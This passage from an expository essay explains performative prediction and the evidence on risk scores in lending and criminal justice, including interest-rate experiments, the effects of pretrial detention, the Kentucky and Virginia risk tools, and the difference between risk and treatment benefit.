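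Koepke and Robinson argue from how developers build the tools and what reforms are meant to do, not from errors measured before and after a reform. A direct test would compare the rate of missed hearings at each score before and after the reform, separating defendants whom judges would have released under the old rules from those released only because of the new ones. It would also need a period without other upheavals. The follow-up period in the latest review of PATTERN, the federal prison tool, extended into the pandemic, when lockdowns affected both people's opportunities to offend and police work.

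## When the score changes the outcome, and when risk does not show who benefits

A lender can change default rates by acting on its own risk scores. If it charges a high interest rate to people it scores as risky, the larger payments may cause some of the defaults that the scores predicted. A pandemic, by contrast, can change default rates at every lender, whatever scores they use.

### Predictions that change their own outcome

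Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. The prediction can make that outcome more or less likely. A lender that predicts default may charge an interest rate the borrower cannot afford, and so cause the default. A forecast of burglary on a certain street may bring police officers who deter the burglars.

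Goodhart's law usually involves people who aim at a measure, but a borrower who can't afford a higher rate may have done nothing to affect her score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, likewise treats performative prediction as more than a new name for Goodhart's law. Perdomo and colleagues do include, as a special case, people who alter their records to get a better score.

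Developers ordinarily look for the model with the smallest error on a fixed population. Perdomo and colleagues let the population depend on the model. Write θ for a model, D(θ) for the records that result once an institution acts on it, and ℓ for the size of a prediction error. The model's performative risk is its average error on the records it helps to produce:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], where the records Z come from D(θ)

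A performatively optimal model has the lowest possible PR. A model θ* is performatively stable if no other model would fit its own records better:

θ* minimises E[ℓ(Z; θ)] over θ, where Z comes from D(θ*)

A developer who retrains a stable model on new data gets the same model back.

A hypothetical lender has 1,000 borrowers with identical credit files. Each has a 10% chance of defaulting at a 10% interest rate and a 16% chance at a 20% rate. The lender charges the 20% rate to anyone whose predicted risk is above 12%.

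| | Model predicts 16% | Model predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate charged | 20% | 10% |
| Defaults | 160 | 100 |
| Prediction after retraining | 16% | 10% |
| Mean squared error | 0.134 | 0.090 |

Both models are stable and perfectly calibrated. A lender that starts with the first model will see its forecast come true every year, although the higher rate causes 60 of the 160 defaults. No hold-out sample would reveal these extra defaults, because everyone in it would have paid the same rate. Profits may not reveal them either. On one-year loans of $10,000, if each default costs $6,000 and brings in no interest, the lender earns $720,000 at the high rate and $300,000 at the low one. The lender could discover the extra defaults by charging the low rate to a random sample of these borrowers.

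When a prediction leads to action that prevents the predicted outcome, retraining the model can make its predictions swing back and forth without ever stabilizing. Suppose a court sends reminders to defendants whose predicted risk of missing a hearing is above 15%. A group with a 20% risk gets reminders, and its rate of missed hearings falls to 8%. The retrained model predicts 8%, so the reminders stop and the rate goes back to 20%.

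Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly curved and small changes in the model have only small effects on the population. Sharp cutoffs like the two above can violate the last condition. They also give conditions under which stable and optimal models are close together. Without such conditions, the two can be far apart. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which retraining settles on the model with the highest performative risk.

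Even an optimal model is best only at prediction. Perdomo and colleagues give a biased-coin example that can be adapted to lending. Let X be 1 for riskier borrowers and −1 for safer ones. The model predicts a default risk of ½ + θX, and the true risk is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε measures how strongly the model influences the true risk. The stable model has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the optimal one has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

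With μ and ε both at 0.2, a model that rated everyone at 50% would leave the riskier group with a true risk of 70%. The stable model correctly predicts 75% for them. The optimal model predicts 83% and pushes their true risk up to 77%. Its squared error is still smaller (0.183 against 0.188) because outcomes that are closer to certain are easier to predict. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that practical tests can't distinguish from the truth, and raises the question of whether such a model has any value.

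### Experiments with interest rates

It is hard to tell from ordinary loan records how much a high interest rate causes default, because people who accept expensive loans differ from people who accept cheap ones. Suppose 16% of borrowers with expensive loans default, compared with 10% of those with cheap loans. If 13% of the borrowers with expensive loans would have defaulted at the low rate too, the higher rate explains three of the six percentage points, and differences between the two groups (selection) explain the other three.

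In *Observing Unobservables*, Karlan and Zinman (2009) separated the effect of the interest rate on repayment from the effect of selection, using a South African lender that typically charged 200% a year. The lender wrote to 57,533 former clients with good repayment records and offered each a randomly chosen interest rate. Of these, 4,348 applied and got a loan. The loan officer learned the actual rate only after approving a client, and for 41% it was lower than the rate in the letter. Clients who had accepted the same offer therefore paid different rates, and any difference in their repayment was due to the rate. Differences in repayment between clients who paid the same rate but had accepted different offers were due to selection.

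The current rate had a weak effect. Only one of eight estimates was even marginally significant, and it implied that cutting the monthly rate by one percentage point reduced the time clients spent in arrears by about 3%. None of the selection estimates was significant. A promise about future rates had a much larger effect. The lender told a random 47% of clients that they would keep their rate on any new loan for a year if they stayed in good standing, and default among them was 13% to 21% below average, depending on the measure. These clients seem to have responded more to what they could lose by defaulting than to the size of their payments. But they were proven borrowers with mostly four-month loans, so a high rate had little time to build up debt.

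*Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards* (Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) studies a 26-month experiment in Mexico that began in March 2007. A bank randomly assigned interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45% to 144,000 people who already held its credit card, so the rates could not affect who took out a card. At the highest rate, about 19% defaulted during the experiment, and cutting the rate to 15% lowered that by 2.5 percentage points. The main reason appears to be that interest compounds on existing debt, since the reduction was concentrated among people who had used most of their credit limit.

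This is good evidence that a higher rate can cause default, but the effect was much smaller than experts expected. Mexican regulators predicted that the cut would lower default by 8.6 points within 18 months, but it fell by about one point. Losing a formal job raised default by 7.6 points over the same length of time. Castellanos and colleagues calculate that a peso lost to interest had a similar effect to a peso lost with a job, so job loss raised default more because it cost people more.

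*Measuring the Welfare Cost of Asymmetric Information in Consumer Credit Markets* (DeFusco, Tang and Yannelis, 2021) reports an experiment on about 11,000 approved applicants at a Chinese online lender. Raising the offered rate by ten percentage points increased charge-offs, the debts the lender wrote off, by about one point. The increase was larger among people with low credit scores, whom a score-based lender would charge most. However, the lender varied only the rate it offered, so the result combines the rate's effect on repayment with its effect on who took the loan.

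The invented jump from 10% to 16% is at the high end of what the evidence supports. In Mexico, a 1% change in the interest rate changed default by about 0.2%. If that proportion held for larger changes, a lender would have to quadruple its rate to raise default from 10% to 16%. Castellanos and colleagues list other estimates, from almost zero to 2.2%, and at 2.2% a rate increase of about a quarter would be enough.

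### What detention does to later outcomes

Courts intervene much more heavily than lenders. In *The Effects of Pretrial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment*, Dobbie, Goldin and Yang (2018) used the near-random assignment of strict and lenient bail judges to measure the effects of detention. Detention made conviction significantly more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. In an earlier version (2016), they found that detention reduced missed hearings and crime before trial but had no detectable effect on future crime. They also found suggestive evidence that detention reduced formal employment. They think detained defendants bargain from a weaker position, and that a conviction then makes it harder to find work.

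Pretrial detention can raise later risk scores because most recidivism tools count past convictions. Suppose a judge detains one of two otherwise identical defendants and releases the other. The detained defendant pleads guilty to get home, while prosecutors drop the case against the released one. The detained defendant's next risk score will be higher, even if detention did not change their chance of offending.

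*The Hidden Costs of Pretrial Detention Revisited* (2022) found that people detained before trial were also more likely to be sentenced to incarceration, and their sentences tended to be longer. Released defendants fared better at sentencing even if they had missed court or been rearrested. Part of that gap may reflect differences between the people judges detain and those they release, so this finding is weaker evidence than the comparison of strict and lenient judges.

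Incarceration after conviction seems to affect crime differently. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared people in Virginia whose risk scores fell just above or just below a cutoff that influenced sentencing, and found that incarceration reduced recidivism for up to seven years after the sentence. The two results need not conflict. Jail before trial is usually shorter than a felony sentence, and the Virginia follow-up began at sentencing, so it included time when people were locked up and had little chance to offend outside.

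### High risk and high benefit

An intervention's treatment effect on a person is the difference between the person's outcome with it and without it. A risk score estimates only one of those outcomes. Suppose a court can offer transport and reminders to two of these four invented defendants:

| Defendant | Risk of missing a hearing without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2 points |
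| B | 60% | 56% | 4 points |
| C | 40% | 15% | 25 points |
| D | 20% | 10% | 10 points |

A court using a perfectly accurate risk score would select A and B, and could expect to prevent 0.06 missed hearings. Helping C and D instead would prevent 0.35, nearly six times as many. A may be avoiding court on purpose, while C may only need a lift. Improving the score's AUC or calibration would not change which two people the court selects. The care-management programmes discussed earlier have the same problem.

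In the Mexican experiment, cardholders who had been with the bank for less than a year were the riskiest, with a default rate of 36%, but cutting their interest rate had no detectable effect. Those who had been with it for more than two years defaulted half as often, and the cut did help them. A bank that gave its lowest rates to the riskiest customers to prevent defaults would have chosen the wrong group.

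Risk can still be a good enough guide to benefit. Someone with a 3% risk cannot gain more than three percentage points, so a score at least rules out people with little to gain. If an intervention removes the same proportion of everyone's risk, ranking people by risk also ranks them by benefit. A programme that cut every risk by a quarter would lower A's risk by 20 points, B's by 15, C's by ten and D's by five. Detention removes nearly all of a defendant's risk of missing court, so the number of missed hearings it prevents depends almost entirely on that risk. The simulated gains from bail algorithms rest on this logic, which is reasonable for missed hearings but does not show how detention affects convictions or jobs.

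Another reason to use risk is that it takes less data to estimate than benefit does. With 400 people, a court can estimate a risk of 20% to within about four percentage points. Estimating a treatment effect that precisely takes about 1,600 people, half of them randomly assigned to the intervention. If the true effect is only five points, a margin of four is nearly useless, and narrowing it to one point takes about 25,600 people. A court that wants separate estimates for many kinds of defendant will seldom have enough people, and a noisy ranking by benefit could do worse than a precise ranking by risk.

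Targeting people by risk is hardest to justify when those at highest risk face problems that the intervention doesn't address. This may have been true of the newest cardholders, who were about a third more likely to lose a formal job than the longest-standing customers.

### Kentucky and Virginia

The best way to tell whether scores help is to look at what happened after courts adopted them. In a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) stress that the effects depend heavily on how judges use the tools.

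Kentucky made pretrial risk assessment mandatory in 2011. Megan Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law and found only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed hearings and pretrial crime also rose. Research on pretrial tools, including Stevenson's, found that racial disparities grew after the tools were adopted, but Stevenson and Doleac attribute this largely to judges in some regions using them more than judges in others. If judges in mostly white counties follow a tool's advice to release people and judges elsewhere ignore it, the statewide gap widens even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently.

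In July 2002, Virginia introduced a statewide risk score for nonviolent felony cases to help divert the lowest-risk quarter of these offenders from jail or prison. The tool predicted a new felony conviction within three years. It covered drug, theft and fraud cases in which the sentencing guidelines called for incarceration and the defendant had no conviction for violence. Low scorers received a recommendation for an alternative punishment, which judges could ignore.

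Stevenson and Doleac first checked whether the recommendation affected sentencing. Defendants who scored just low enough to get it were six percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who scored just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. To measure the overall effect, they compared the change in outcomes for eligible defendants with the change for ineligible ones over the same years.

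Stevenson and Doleac found no net change in incarceration or sentence length. Judges had become more lenient with low-scoring defendants and harsher with everyone else, as though they took the lack of a recommendation as a warning. New felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point, but Stevenson and Doleac conclude only that there is no robust evidence that convictions fell.

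A separate tool for sex offenders could only recommend longer sentences, yet after its adoption people convicted of rape were five percentage points less likely to be incarcerated, and sentences fell by about 24%. Several judges said in interviews that a low score protected them from blame if someone they had treated leniently reoffended.

### How much was due to the judges, and how much to the score

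Judges in Virginia followed the recommendation to divert in only 44% of the nonviolent cases that received one, though prosecutors share the responsibility because most cases end in guilty pleas. Judges departed from the score most systematically for young defendants. Being under 30 added 13 points to a person's score, more than the nine points for five or more earlier incarcerations as an adult, but judges have traditionally treated youth as a reason for leniency. After the tool was introduced, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by four percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges always followed the tool, it rose by 15 percentage points.

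The published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), finds that strict adherence to the score would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for the young. Judges' departures from the score were therefore a large part of why incarceration did not fall. These departures were not necessarily mistakes, because the judges also wanted to be lenient towards the young, an aim that the score does not measure. The omitted-payoff problem with bail is similar.

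It is harder to tell how much each factor contributed to the lack of any fall in reoffending. Incarceration did reduce recidivism in Virginia, so sparing high-risk young people from it probably prevented some of the possible reduction. But the score was also weak, and even under ideal conditions, predictions explained less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. If scores follow a bell curve and about 14% of people reoffend, that corresponds to an AUC of no more than about 0.64, well below PATTERN's. The judges may also have already known much of the information the score provided, and they used it less over time.

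Stevenson and Doleac's estimate of the effect of incarceration on recidivism comes from people near one cutoff. It rules out that prison increased recidivism for them, but it cannot show whether prison prevents more crime among people with higher scores. If the effect of prison does not rise with risk, following a better risk score perfectly could still put the wrong people in prison.

### Testing the intervention

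Liu and colleagues argue that institutions should compare a prediction tool with what they would otherwise use, such as judgement or simple eligibility rules. They report that pretrial detention in New Jersey fell by 67% after a 2017 reform introduced risk scores, but warn that the effects of such tools are difficult to separate from those of wider reforms.

Education provides a cleaner test in the form of a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where a data-driven advising programme raised the graduation rate by seven percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's system for predicting which pupils would drop out suggested that it had little or no effect. The Georgia trial shows that the combination of predictions and advice worked, but not that the predictions were needed. Testing that would require a third group of students who got the same advice without anyone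 using a score to decide who needed it.

A court could test reminders by sending them to a random half of the defendants in each score band. The rate of missed hearings in the other half would show the risk without reminders in each band, and the difference between the halves would show the benefit. If the benefit were largest in the middle bands, as for defendant C, the court could send reminders to defendants in those bands.

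Officials would still have to act on the results. Liu and colleagues describe a large pilot study that gave randomly chosen caseworkers a tool recommending the employment programme with the best estimated treatment effect for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool.
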